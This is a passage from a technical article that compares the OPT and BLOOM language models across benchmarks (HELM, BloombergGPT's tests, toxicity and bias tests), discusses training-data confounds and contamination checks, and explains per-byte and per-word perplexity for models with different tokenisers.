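| Toxicity | How often generated text is toxic |
| Efficiency | The time and resources the model uses |

Every model got the same prompts, normally with five solved examples. The team ran each test three times with a different set of examples each time, and within a run, every question in a scenario used the same set. It kept the prompts simple and did not tune them to any model. It also published every prompt and answer, so a researcher can check how OPT or BLOOM handled a particular question without running either model.

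To rank the models, Liang and colleagues compared each one with every other on every scenario and counted how often it was more accurate. Ten models won clearly more than half of these comparisons. OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 came first, winning over 90%. OPT-175B was the most accurate of the ten open models in the study. BLOOM and J1-Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, were at the bottom of the top ten.

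OPT's advantage shows up in several individual tests. On XSUM, a news summarisation test, it scored 15.6 for word overlap with the reference summary, second to the leader's 17.9. No other model scored above 14. In question answering, OPT was among the three most accurate models on at least one of the nine scenarios, while BLOOM was not in the top three on any of them.

Liang and colleagues attributed BLOOM's generally lower scores to its multilingual training, whose benefits an English-only evaluation does not measure. This is plausible, but HELM does not isolate the effect of multilingual training, because the two models differ in many other ways. HELM's ranking is evidence only about English tasks, since it includes none in French, Arabic or any other language in which BLOOM had far more training text than OPT.

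### Where HELM's order reverses

BLOOM matched or beat OPT on some HELM tests. Both were about 95% accurate at judging film reviews. On CivilComments, which tests whether a model can identify toxic online comments, BLOOM was about 61% accurate with HELM's prompts, while OPT was 50.2% accurate, no better than chance. Only three other models got above 60%, and the rest were at 55% or below. Someone who used HELM's overall ranking to choose an open model for moderating comments would have picked OPT.

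In Meta's own tests, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B beat GPT-3 at spotting racist and sexist statements. But they used a different dataset, different prompts and F1 instead of accuracy, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. OPT's ability to recognise abuse in one dataset evidently did not carry over to the other.

BLOOM also ranked considerably better on robustness and fairness than its accuracy would suggest. This was unusual because the three measures were strongly correlated across the 30 models, and a model that was accurate on clean text was normally accurate on altered text too. OPT ranked worse on robustness than on accuracy, roughly swapping places with GLM-130B, an open model from Tsinghua University. Altering the text cut OPT's accuracy from 51.3% to 8.8% on CivilComments comments that mention Black people, and from 50.8% to 24.3% on those that mention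 White people. BLOOM's improvement in relative rank does not mean that it overtook OPT, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that it did.

Calibration can be poor even where accuracy is high. BLOOM was 95% accurate on film reviews, but its calibration error was 0.353, where 0 is perfect, and the researchers called it quite miscalibrated. This matters for projects that use the model's probabilities as scores, as Huynh and colleagues did for chatbot replies, but not for those that use only its answers.

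HELM is a better guide than BigScience's tests to how the models handle English tasks, since it covers more of them and the models can do many of them well. But HELM's main results rest on a single prompt format, while BigScience averaged over five prompts per task, which guards against one unlucky wording. Liang and colleagues found that changing the format could move a model's accuracy by tens of points, and that the best format differed from model to model. Both models were among the best in HELM at predicting ordinary text, but doing well at this did not reliably go with accuracy on tasks.

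### BLOOM-176B against OPT-66B

Bloomberg's researchers trained a financial model of about 50 billion parameters and compared it with three open models, which they ran themselves: BLOOM-176B, OPT-66B and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX. Their general-purpose tests give these averages, in percent:

| Group of tests | Solved examples | OPT-66B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench Hard, 23 difficult tasks | 3 | 39.6 | 44.9 |
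| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 5 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| Knowledge, 4 tasks | 1 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| Reading comprehension, 6 tasks | 1 | 50.2 | 49.4 |
| Linguistic tasks, 11 scores | 1 | 58.6 | 58.3 |

BLOOM has 2.7 times as many parameters as OPT-66B. Its leads in the first three rows could come from size alone, and the table cannot show how it would have done against OPT-175B. The last two rows are more favourable to OPT, since OPT-66B kept up with a larger model.

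BLOOM's largest lead was over OPT-66B on BIG-bench Hard, where two of the 23 tasks account for about 40% of the difference between the models' averages. On Dyck Languages, which asks the model to close a sequence of brackets correctly, BLOOM scored 42.0% and OPT-66B scored 14.8%. On evaluating logical expressions, BLOOM scored 69.2% and OPT-66B scored 48.4%. Across all 23 tasks, BLOOM beat OPT-66B on 15, tied on three and lost on five.

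OPT and BLOOM each scored higher on three of the six reading comprehension tasks. Their averages were nearly equal, but the gaps on some tasks were large. OPT scored 58.0% to BLOOM's 47.2% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, while BLOOM scored 26.7% to OPT's 18.8% on MultiRC.

The two models' linguistic averages are close partly because they include tasks that neither model could do. ANLI is a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. In its three rounds, OPT-66B scored between 33.1% and 34.9%, and BLOOM between 33.6% and 35.2%. GPT-3's published scores were no better. On WiC, where guessing gives 50%, OPT scored 52.5% and BLOOM 50.2%. The three ANLI rounds and WiC make up over a third of each linguistic average. A new comparison should report such tasks separately or leave them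 out.

BLOOM's lead on CB in the same table is larger, at 48.2% to 44.6%, but the test has 56 questions, so the difference is two correct answers, 27 to 25.

The GPT-3 scores printed beside these results have the same weakness as those in the OPT paper. *BloombergGPT* copies them from OpenAI's 2020 paper, except for the MMLU score, which comes from the researchers who created that test. On MultiRC, the task Meta could not reproduce, GPT-3's copied score is 72.9%, 46 points above BLOOM's. The next largest gap between the two models on the reading tests is 24 points. A different set-up might explain the MultiRC gap, but Bloomberg's own model scored 62.3% in the set-up that gave BLOOM 26.7%, so a high score was possible there. On WiC, GPT-3's copied one-shot score is 48.6%, close to chance like the other models' scores, which makes its zero-shot 0% look even more like an error.

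### How later papers retell the results

Surveys often reduce a comparison to one sentence, which can be wrong. In *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues (2023) wrote in their descriptions of both families that the BLOOM team had shown OPT to be worse than BLOOM at every model size. That team, Le Scao and colleagues, had found OPT generally ahead with no examples in the prompt, BLOOM level or ahead with one example, and no consistent difference between the families.

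The survey then attributes the supposed gap to OPT's smaller training dataset. The dataset was smaller, but BigScience did not find the gap in its tests. HELM had evaluated BLOOM the year before the survey and placed it below OPT, but Kucharavy and colleagues wrote that no third party had yet evaluated BLOOM. A reader who relied on the survey would have ranked the two models wrongly on English tasks and had no reason to doubt the ranking.

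*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) more carefully repeats Bloomberg's finding that its model scored closer to BLOOM than to OPT on BIG-bench Hard. The survey gives the parameter count next to each model's name, which makes clear that the comparison is between BLOOM-176B and OPT-66B. Without the sizes, the same sentence would read as evidence that BLOOM is the better family.

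Before citing a comparison second-hand, a researcher should therefore check in the original which size of each model the team ran, how many solved examples the prompt contained, and whether the team measured both scores itself.

### What later open models did to the rankings

Liang and colleagues credited OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B with greatly narrowing the gap between open models and the rest during 2022. Within a few months, a newer open model had passed both OPT and BLOOM. Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (de Wynter, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with BLOOM, OPT and six other models.

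They gave each model 75 prompts, 15 from each of five kinds: blog posts, scientific papers, factual questions, famous speeches and articles to continue, and well-known opening lines. They ran each prompt five times and kept the longest text. People then marked the flaws in each text, and the researchers used online plagiarism checkers to look for memorised passages. The figures are shares of the texts:

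| | BLOOM | OPT | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical errors | 45% | 40% | 17% |
| Factual errors | 49% | 48% | 36% |
| Poor grammar, formatting or argument | 73% | 79% | 56% |
| Personal information, or claims falsely attributed to real people | 15% | 25% | 9% |
| Memorised text, according to at least one checker | 53% | 65% | 83% |

LLaMA's texts had fewer flaws of every kind than those of BLOOM or OPT. Neither BLOOM nor OPT was clearly better than the other. OPT did better by four texts out of 75 on logic and by one on facts, while BLOOM did better by four on grammar and argument and by eight on personal information, the largest gap.

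The comparison with LLaMA has two limits. When a model had no online interface, de Wynter and colleagues ran the largest version that would fit on a machine with eight processors, so the models may differ in size. LLaMA's texts also contained memorised passages more often. Across the nine models, those that repeated more existing text tended to write better, so some of LLaMA's advantage may come from reproducing its training data.

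LLaMA's results also changed what counted as a good score for a model's size. Meta had needed 175 billion parameters for OPT to roughly match GPT-3. A LLaMA model with about 13 billion parameters matched GPT-3 too, and Kucharavy and colleagues noted that it fitted in the memory of a single consumer graphics card. Smaller models had already done well in HELM, where two of the five most accurate had only about 52 billion parameters, less than a third of BLOOM's.

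Kucharavy and colleagues traced the change to the same research that had led BigScience to lengthen BLOOM's training run. OPT and BLOOM each processed about two tokens of training text per parameter. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google's DeepMind, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and LLaMA followed the same approach. OPT and BLOOM probably saw too little text to do as well as their size allowed, so their scores are a poor guide to what a 175-billion-parameter model can do.

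## Tracing a difference to the training data

Researchers who find a gap between OPT and BLOOM often put it down to the training data. Zhang and colleagues gave Reddit as a likely reason for OPT's toxic output, and the HELM team attributed BLOOM's lower accuracy to its many languages. Both explanations are plausible, but scores from two finished models cannot confirm either of them, because the corpus is only one of the things that differ. The tokeniser, the shape of the network, the position method and the amount of training also differ, and so do several choices that rarely appear beside the scores:

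| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Date of web and news text | News up to September 2021 | Largest web source dates from February 2021 |
| Dropout | 10% | None |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU |
| Learning rate | Straight-line fall planned over 300 billion tokens, changed by hand during the run | Cosine-shaped fall planned over 410 billion tokens, but training ended at 366 billion |
| Text per training step | 2 million tokens | About 4 million tokens |
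| Number format | float16 | bfloat16, which covers a wider range of values |

*Dropout* sets a random share of the network's numbers to zero at each training step, which discourages memorising. An *activation function* is a fixed formula that each layer applies to its numbers.

Running more benchmarks does not remove these confounds, because every benchmark compares the same two models, with all the same differences between them. A pattern across benchmarks can still make one cause more likely. If BLOOM beats OPT-175B on the French version of a test but trails it on the English version, the mix of languages in the training data explains that better than the learning rate does.

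The test code can also produce a gap that looks like a property of the model. In *Understanding BLOOM*, Dakle, Rallabandi and Raghavan (2022) fine-tuned small BLOOM models to judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At first the models never answered "neither". Scores improved after the team changed the padding, the filler tokens that bring inputs to the same length.

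The age of the training text matters more when one model is much newer than the other. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the date, filtering or sources of the data. Models did worse on test data from before or after their training text was collected, and further training on the task did not close the gap. The loss was greater in larger models. OPT's and BLOOM's sources are close enough in age that this matters little when comparing the two, but it would put both at a disadvantage against a 2026 model on recent text.

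### Stereotypes, hate speech and Reddit

Meta's comparison of OPT with GPT-3 is the best-known case of an explanation from data. The two models are the same size and have similar designs, so there are fewer confounds than between OPT and BLOOM. Zhang and colleagues reported these scores:

| Test | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, preference for stereotypes (50 means none) | 67.2 | 69.5 |
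| StereoSet, preference for stereotypes (50 means none) | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| StereoSet, combined score (higher is better) | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Hate speech detection, F1, no solved examples | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Hate speech detection, F1, one example | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Hate speech detection, F1, several examples, answer yes or no | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Hate speech detection, F1, several examples, "neither" allowed | 0.672 | 0.812 |

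CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair describe different groups, and one repeats a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely. OPT did worse than GPT-3 in seven of the nine categories, including gender and race. It did better on religion and the same on disability. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to the training data, citing earlier evidence that the Reddit collection they used contains more stereotypes and discriminatory text than sources such as Wikipedia.

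StereoSet does not fit that explanation well. It measures how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite (SS), and how often it prefers a sensible sentence to a meaningless one (LMS). The combined score (ICAT) is:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The combined StereoSet score is 74.8 × 40.1 / 50 = 60.0 for OPT and 77.6 × 39.2 / 50 = 60.8 for GPT-3. OPT's score is lower only because it chose the meaningless sentence more often, and it preferred stereotypes slightly less than GPT-3 did. If Reddit data had made OPT favour stereotypes in general, both tests should show it. The CrowS-Pairs gap is also small, about 35 of 1,508 pairs.

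OPT detected hate speech better than GPT-3 in all four set-ups, as we would expect if Reddit had helped. But the largest gap comes from a drop in GPT-3's score. Solved examples normally help, yet GPT-3 fell from 0.628 to 0.354 on the yes-or-no question when the prompt contained several of them. It scored 0.672 when the prompt allowed "neither" as an answer. In the other three set-ups, OPT's lead is between 0.04 and 0.14. Extra Reddit text in OPT's corpus could explain a steady lead, but not GPT-3's drop. That drop might come from a prompt that happened to work badly, or from the safety controls that Zhang and colleagues suspected in OpenAI's interface.

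If the interface caused the gap, the gap should disappear when researchers run GPT-3 directly from its weights. OpenAI never released the weights and has since retired the model, so nobody outside the company can check this. If Reddit caused the gap, OPT should also beat open models trained without Reddit comments, which researchers can run directly. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, is a suitable comparison for OPT-13B and OPT-30B because EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, which has no Reddit comments. This comparison takes little compute, but the models also differ in other ways. A cleaner test is to train the same small model twice, with and without Reddit comments.

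Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did this with 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0% to 25% of the corpus, in steps of five points. They trained each version twice from different random starting points. As the share of 4chan rose, the models got steadily better at recognising toxic statements. They also wrote more toxic text, at least up to a 20% share. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, output toxicity averaged 31 out of 100 for the clean model and 46 for the model with 10% 4chan.

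So adding one kind of text can produce both of OPT's traits, more toxic output and better detection. This makes the Reddit explanation more credible but doesn't prove it, because Reddit is milder than 4chan and the largest of these models was trained on about 26 billion tokens, less than a tenth of OPT's total. Li and colleagues also added the 4chan posts on top of the clean data, so the 4chan models were trained on up to 28% more text than the clean one, which may have improved their scores on general knowledge.

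Toxicity in a base model is also a poor predictor of toxicity after further training. When Li and colleagues trained the models to prefer better answers, the 10% model's output became less toxic than the clean model's (13 against 30 on the same prompts). They think that a model trained on more abusive text represents abuse more distinctly, which makes the abuse easier to suppress. Someone choosing a base model to fine-tune should therefore compare the candidates after fine-tuning.

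Even within OPT's corpus, sources other than Reddit could explain a difference in toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found that books and web pages, both of which are in OPT's corpus, contributed most to toxic output in their models, and that books were the most toxic part of the Pile. They also found that removing low-quality text made the models' output more toxic, although text rated high and low in quality scored about the same for toxicity.

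Zhang and colleagues' dialogue safety tests included a model with 2.7 billion parameters that Meta had trained on Reddit. This model and OPT-175B gave unsafe replies at the same rate (0.261) in realistic conversations. OPT gave them far less often in harmless conversations (0.033 against 0.300) but more often in the test's "unsafe" category (0.567 against 0.450). BlenderBot 1, which Meta made by training the Reddit model further on curated conversations, was safer in every category. The extra training probably caused the improvement, because the two models share their original training. OPT and the Reddit model differ in size and in most of their data, so their mixed results are weak evidence of how Reddit data affected OPT.

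### Two misleading numbers for BLOOM

Comparing BLOOM's bias and toxicity scores with OPT's is even riskier. BLOOM scored 49.8 on English CrowS-Pairs in BigScience's tests, while OPT's score was 69.5. This gap does not show that careful data selection reduced BLOOM's bias, because BigScience used a revised version of the dataset and a different method, with prompts that asked the model which statement was likelier or more realistic. BigScience took BLOOM's score as a sign of little bias, but a model that cannot follow such prompts and answers at random would also score about 50. To compare the families, a researcher would have to run both on the same version of the dataset with the same scoring.

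Dakle and colleagues gave BLOOM-1.7B the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the toxicity of its continuations with an automatic classifier. The average was 0.26, against 0.313 for GPT-2 and 0.331 for GPT-3. In Meta's tests, OPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. Together, these results are weak evidence that BLOOM is the least toxic of these models and OPT the most, or that BLOOM's hand-picked sources explain the difference, because Meta used a different sample of the prompts and BLOOM-1.7B has about a hundredth of the parameters of OPT-175B. HELM tested the full-size BLOOM and found its English output slightly more toxic than average. Dakle and colleagues left the cause of BLOOM-1.7B's low score as an open question.

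### Casual language and the dialogue study

Huynh and colleagues used training data to explain how well models rate chatbot conversations. Two of the eight datasets described earlier come from a set of 124 conversations that people had rated for qualities such as fluency and relevance, and the team also tested the models on each of those qualities separately. Their largest model was Microsoft's TNLGv2, with 530 billion parameters, whose training data leaves out the parts of the Pile that contain natural dialogue. The figures below are rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

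| Quality rated | TNLGv2 6.7B | TNLGv2 530B | BLOOM-7.1B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is understandable | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.159 | 0.131 | 0.073 |
| Reply is fluent | 0.164 | 0.195 | 0.111 | 0.201 | 0.188 |
| Reply overall | 0.371 | 0.475 | 0.274 | 0.368 | 0.433 |
| Whole conversation overall | 0.630 | 0.688 | 0.531 | 0.374 | 0.530 |

BLOOM and OPT-6.7B did better than TNLGv2, a model about 80 times their size, at judging whether a reply is understandable. Huynh and colleagues concluded that the casual language in the smaller models' training data, Reddit in OPT's case, resembles the conversations more closely than TNLGv2's formal training text does.

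The rest of the table gives this explanation little support. OPT saw far more casual English than BLOOM, yet BLOOM has the higher score for understandability. OPT-30B read the same text as OPT-6.7B, but its correlation on understandability is low enough to be chance. BLOOM is behind the small TNLGv2 on fluency, where casual language should also help. When the models rated only overall quality on the eight datasets, with four solved examples in the prompt, OPT-6.7B beat the small TNLGv2 on five and BLOOM lost to it on all eight. Casual data may have helped OPT, but it does not explain BLOOM's scores. Testing the idea properly would require two versions of one model, trained with and without dialogue.

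### BigScience's one-factor experiments

BigScience ran such experiments before it settled BLOOM's design. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which is separate from the paper that introduced BLOOM, describes how the team trained models of 1.3 billion parameters, changing one thing at a time. Each score below is the average accuracy on 27 English tasks with no solved examples in the prompt. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

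| Change | Corpus and tokens | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only → 13 languages | OSCAR, 112 billion | 41.72 | 38.55 | −3.17 |
| OSCAR → C4 (both filtered web pages) | 112 billion | 41.72 | 42.77 | +1.05 |
| OSCAR → the Pile | 112 billion | 41.72 | 42.79 | +1.07 |
| Learned positions → ALiBi | OSCAR, 112 billion | 41.71 | 43.70 | +1.99 |
| GELU → SwiGLU (a newer activation function) | The Pile, 112 billion | 42.79 | 42.95 | +0.16 |
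| Extra normalisation step added | The Pile, 300 billion | 43.46 | 42.24 | −1.22 |

Training on multilingual data had the largest effect. On the 27 tasks, the English-only model scored 8.4 points above chance and the multilingual one 5.2, so mixing in 12 other languages reduced the margin over chance by more than a third. But the multilingual model gained abilities that these tasks do not measure. On a test of judging pairs of statements in eight languages, it averaged 44.5%, the same as XGLM, a multilingual Meta model with 1.7 billion parameters and over four times as much training text. The English-only model has no reported score on that test, so the experiment measures the losses from multilingual data more fully than the gains.

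Both models in this controlled comparison were trained on 112 billion tokens, so the multilingual one got much less English. The experiment therefore cannot show whether it did worse because it had less English or because the other languages took up some of its limited capacity. The same question applies to the full-size BLOOM and OPT. If English makes up the same share of BLOOM's tokens as of its bytes, BLOOM was trained on about 110 billion tokens of English, against about 300 billion for OPT.

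The table also shows that architecture, as well as data, is a likely source of a gap between OPT and BLOOM. ALiBi improved scores by nearly twice as much as replacing OSCAR with a better English corpus did. BLOOM uses ALiBi, the extra normalisation step and multilingual data, while OPT, as far as its paper shows, uses none of them. If the three effects simply added up, a small model with all three would score 2.4 points below one with none. But Le Scao and colleagues did not test the combinations, and they measured the normalisation step on a different corpus with a longer training run.

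Small differences in these trials may not be meaningful. GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, scored 42.94, half a point below BigScience's longest run on that corpus. If two teams' models can differ by that much when trained on the same data, the 0.16-point difference between the two activation functions is weak evidence that either is better.

The 1.3B model that Le Scao and colleagues trained longest on the Pile scored 43.46, while OpenAI's Babbage, which they believed to be the same size, scored 45.30. They thought OpenAI's training data was the most likely reason but admitted that they could not check this, since nobody outside OpenAI has that data. A footnote gives Babbage's newer name as text-babbage-001, and OpenAI used names of that form for instruction-tuned models. If Babbage was instruction-tuned, that alone could explain the gap.

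These results may also not hold at 176 billion parameters. BigScience noted evidence that models above about 6.7 billion parameters start to behave differently internally, with a few extreme values in their activations, which casts doubt on conclusions drawn from 1.3-billion-parameter models. Multilingual training may harm performance less as models grow. Le Scao and colleagues trained multilingual models of 0.3 to 6 billion parameters. Those under a billion got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, as though the larger languages were displacing them, while the largest model improved in every language. BLOOM roughly equals OPT on SuperGLUE, as it might if the harm were smaller at full size, but its lower ranking in HELM would fit harm that persists.

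### Controlled model suites

A *controlled model suite* is a set of models trained the same way except for one deliberately varied factor. The OPT family is an imperfect suite for studying the effect of size, because settings such as the learning rate also vary with size. Neither OPT nor BLOOM is a suite for studying the effect of training data, because each developer trained its whole family on one corpus.

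EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, and then trained every size again on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. All models trained on the same copy received the same text in the same order. The second set is relevant to OPT because Zhang and colleagues found the Pile full of duplicates and advised others to remove them. EleutherAI found no clear benefit from doing so in its own models. A researcher who suspects that duplicates explain a difference between two unrelated models can therefore start by comparing the two sets of Pythia models.

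Researchers can add new text to the training data while keeping all the old text, as Li and colleagues did, but this increases the total amount of training. They can also keep the total fixed, as BigScience did with its multilingual model, so that the new text replaces some of the old. Testing whether a kind of text does harm in itself requires the first design, but a developer with a fixed computing budget needs the second, because any text they add takes the place of other text.

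Before comparing the finished models, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each one on the test task in the same way, so that any systematic difference in scores had to come from the original training data. This avoids the risk that one model scores higher merely because it handles the wording of a prompt better, but the scores then describe the fine-tuned models.

For OPT and BLOOM, the direct test would be to train four small models, pairing each family's design with each family's corpus. If scores depended on the corpus regardless of design, the data would be the better explanation. The four runs would also show whether a design suits one corpus more than the other, which trials that vary one factor at a time cannot. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 1.3B model on 112 billion tokens would take about 2,400 A100 hours at the speed BigScience assumed.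 All four would take under 10,000 hours, less than 1% of BLOOM's training run. Getting the data would be harder, since outsiders cannot simply download either corpus whole.

### Checking for contamination

Training data that contains test material, or text very like it, can also raise a model's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. This is called *contamination*, and it distorts a comparison when it affects one model more than the other. Comparisons with BLOOM need particular care because BigScience deliberately included existing question answering, summarisation and dialogue datasets in ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus.

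| Check | OPT | BLOOM | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the corpus for test items | Only by rebuilding it from the public components | Search tool for ROOTS; 223 datasets shared | Paraphrases and translations |
| Use a test written after the data was collected | Anything after September 2021 | Anything after training began in March 2022 | New text that repeats old text |
| Use a hidden test set | Needs the help of whoever holds the set | The same | Training text from the same source as the hidden set |

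When the corpus is open, searching it is the most informative check. In 2023, BigScience researchers built a tool that searches all of ROOTS for an exact string or for similar passages. The researcher should search for the question and answer separately from any accompanying passage. BoolQ, for example, takes its passages from Wikipedia, which is in both models' training data, so finding a passage in the corpus does not mean that the question was there too. If the search finds contaminated items, the researcher should score both models again without them.

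Meta removed duplicates and discarded parts of its sources when it built OPT's training data, so a match in one of the component datasets shows only that the model may have seen the text. Finding no match is also weak evidence if the search covers few items.

Tests written after 2022 cannot have been in either model's training corpus, since the weights have not changed. The models may still do worse on them because language and facts change, as Longpre and colleagues found. This affects OPT and BLOOM about equally, so a new test can still rank them against each other.

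### OPT's ConvAI2 check

Zhang and colleagues ran several of these checks on one suspicious result. ConvAI2 is a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. OPT-175B was not trained for the task, yet its perplexity on the public validation set was 10.8, nearly as good as the 10.2 of BlenderBot 1, which was trained for it. The 2.7-billion-parameter Reddit model scored 18.9. The team worried that the conversations had leaked into OPT's training data.

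Meta's researchers searched OPT's training corpus for the first conversation in the ConvAI2 dataset and did not find it. This is weak evidence that the dataset was absent, because the corpus could still contain its other conversations. Stronger evidence came from ConvAI2's hidden test set, which its makers have never published. OPT's perplexity there was 10.7, and the word overlap between its replies and the human ones (unigram F1) was 0.185, the same as on the public set.

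A rough calculation shows how much leakage this comparison could detect. OPT's perplexity of 10.7 on the hidden set is an average loss of 2.37 per token. Suppose OPT had memorised a tenth of the public set and predicted that part with a loss of only 0.5. Its average loss on the public set would then be 0.9 × 2.37 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.18, which is a perplexity of 8.9. Its actual perplexity there was 10.8, slightly worse than on the hidden set, so leakage on that scale is very unlikely. If OPT had memorised only 1% of the public set, its perplexity would have been about 10.5, and a difference that small could easily arise because one set is slightly harder than the other.

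The team also tested OPT on Multi-Session Chat, a newer dataset in the same style, and got a perplexity of 9.7. They argued that the risk of leakage was minimal because the dataset came out after the Common Crawl snapshot in their corpus. But Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is only one of OPT's sources, and the news articles in the corpus run to September 2021. A researcher relying on dates should use the latest date of any component. The later date probably makes no difference here, since news articles seldom reprint chat datasets.

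### Benchmarks drawn from a training corpus

A test can favour one model even if that model's training data contains none of the test's text. This usually happens when a benchmark uses held-out documents from a corpus on which one of the models was trained. Searching the training data for those documents finds nothing, but the model was trained on millions of others from the same websites with the same formatting.

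Meta trained OPT on eight of the Pile's 22 parts, including patents, film subtitles and Hacker News, so OPT has an advantage on held-out text from those parts. BLOOM may have an advantage on the Pile's code and scientific papers, because Meta left those parts out, while ROOTS contains a large amount of GitHub code and a collection of research papers. A comparison averaged over the whole Pile therefore depends on how much weight each part gets. It is better to report each part separately and to add text from sources that neither corpus used. Le Scao and colleagues avoided the problem in their comparison of corpora by scoring their models on the 27 tasks instead of on held-out text.

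Overlap between training data and test prompts may also affect toxicity tests. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OPT's corpus includes OpenWebText2, a later collection built in the same way, so OPT may have been trained on some of the pages the prompts came from. Continuing a page from its training data could make its output more or less toxic, depending on the page. Researchers could test for this effect by excluding every prompt whose source page appears in OpenWebText2.

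### When nobody can search the corpus

Without the corpus, researchers look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One method is to give the model the first half of a test item and see whether it reproduces the second half word for word. A match on a long and unusual passage is strong evidence of contamination. But training on an item can improve a model's score even if the model can't reproduce the text, so a failure to reproduce it shows little.

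Other methods compare probabilities. If a model gives the published wording of a question a much higher probability than a careful paraphrase, it may have been trained on the original. But published questions are often more natural than their paraphrases, so a model that was never trained on them would also give them higher probabilities. Some benchmark makers add a *canary string*, a long random code, to every file. A model that gives the code an unusually high probability was probably trained on one of the files. This test misses copies of the questions that leave out the code.

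The most practical way to check whether OPT or BLOOM saw test questions during training is to write new questions to the same specification and compare how much each model's score changes. Suppose OPT falls from 60% on the old questions to 50% on the new, while BLOOM falls from 55% to 53%. The new questions may be a little harder, which would affect both models, but OPT's larger fall suggests that it had seen some of the old ones. BLOOM also scores higher on the new questions, which neither model can have seen. The check needs enough new questions to measure a fall of that size, and it cannot identify which old questions a model had seen.

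## Measuring text prediction when tokenisers differ

Researchers can also compare OPT and BLOOM without test questions, by measuring how well each model predicts ordinary text. This avoids choosing a prompt, and it works in any language that has enough text. But the two models split the same text into different tokens, so they make different numbers of predictions. If a researcher averages each model's prediction error over its own tokens, the model that predicts the text worse can get the better score.

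### From total loss to bits per byte

The usual measures all start from the *total loss*, which is the log-likelihood of the whole text with its sign reversed. For a text of N tokens:

total loss = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

The unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural ones, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. The measures differ in what they divide the total loss by:

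loss per token = total loss / tokens

perplexity = exp(total loss / tokens)

bits per byte (BPB) = total loss / (ln 2 × bytes)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Bits per byte (BPB) measures how well a model could compress text. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a model with a BPB of 1 could be used to compress a text to about an eighth of its size.

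Multiplying and dividing by the number of tokens splits BPB into two factors:

BPB = (tokens / bytes) × (total loss / (ln 2 × tokens)) = tokens per byte × bits per token

A tokeniser whose tokens are longer splits a text into fewer tokens, but the average loss per token is usually higher because each one contains more text and is harder to predict. Perplexity reflects only the average loss per token.

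Take an invented text of 1,000 bytes and two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| Tokens per byte | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Bits per token | 2.89 | 3.46 |
| BPB | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but Model B gives the text a higher probability and could compress it to about 87 bytes, compared with about 90 for A. A's perplexity is lower only because it averages A's larger total loss over 50 more predictions.

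### Giving both models the same denominator

Dividing both models' total losses by the same number corrects for the difference in tokenisers. Bits per byte (BPB) uses the number of bytes in the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how lm-eval, EleutherAI's testing software, reports BPB along with perplexity per byte and perplexity per word.

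Perplexity per word is exp(total loss / number of words). Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* to compare small models with different tokenisers. They reasoned that every model assigns a probability to the whole sentence, so dividing by the same number of words makes the scores comparable.

A third remedy converts every perplexity to the token count of one reference tokeniser. Zhang and colleagues did this for OPT's dialogue tests, where they put all the models' perplexities into GPT-2's token space. Without that step, OPT-175B's perplexity on ConvAI2 could not be set against BlenderBot 1's. Taylor and McCoy give a formula for this kind of conversion:

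converted perplexity = perplexity ^ (own tokens / reference tokens)

The perplexity conversion was applied to 18 newer open models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3's tokeniser as the reference. Mixtral's tokeniser produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, and the conversion raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99. Gemma 3 27B's perplexity rose only from 4.74 to 4.90, so it went from looking worse than Mixtral to looking slightly better.

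If the invented text has 170 words, all three remedies put Model B ahead:

| Measure | Denominator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | Each model's own tokens | 7.4 | 11.0 |
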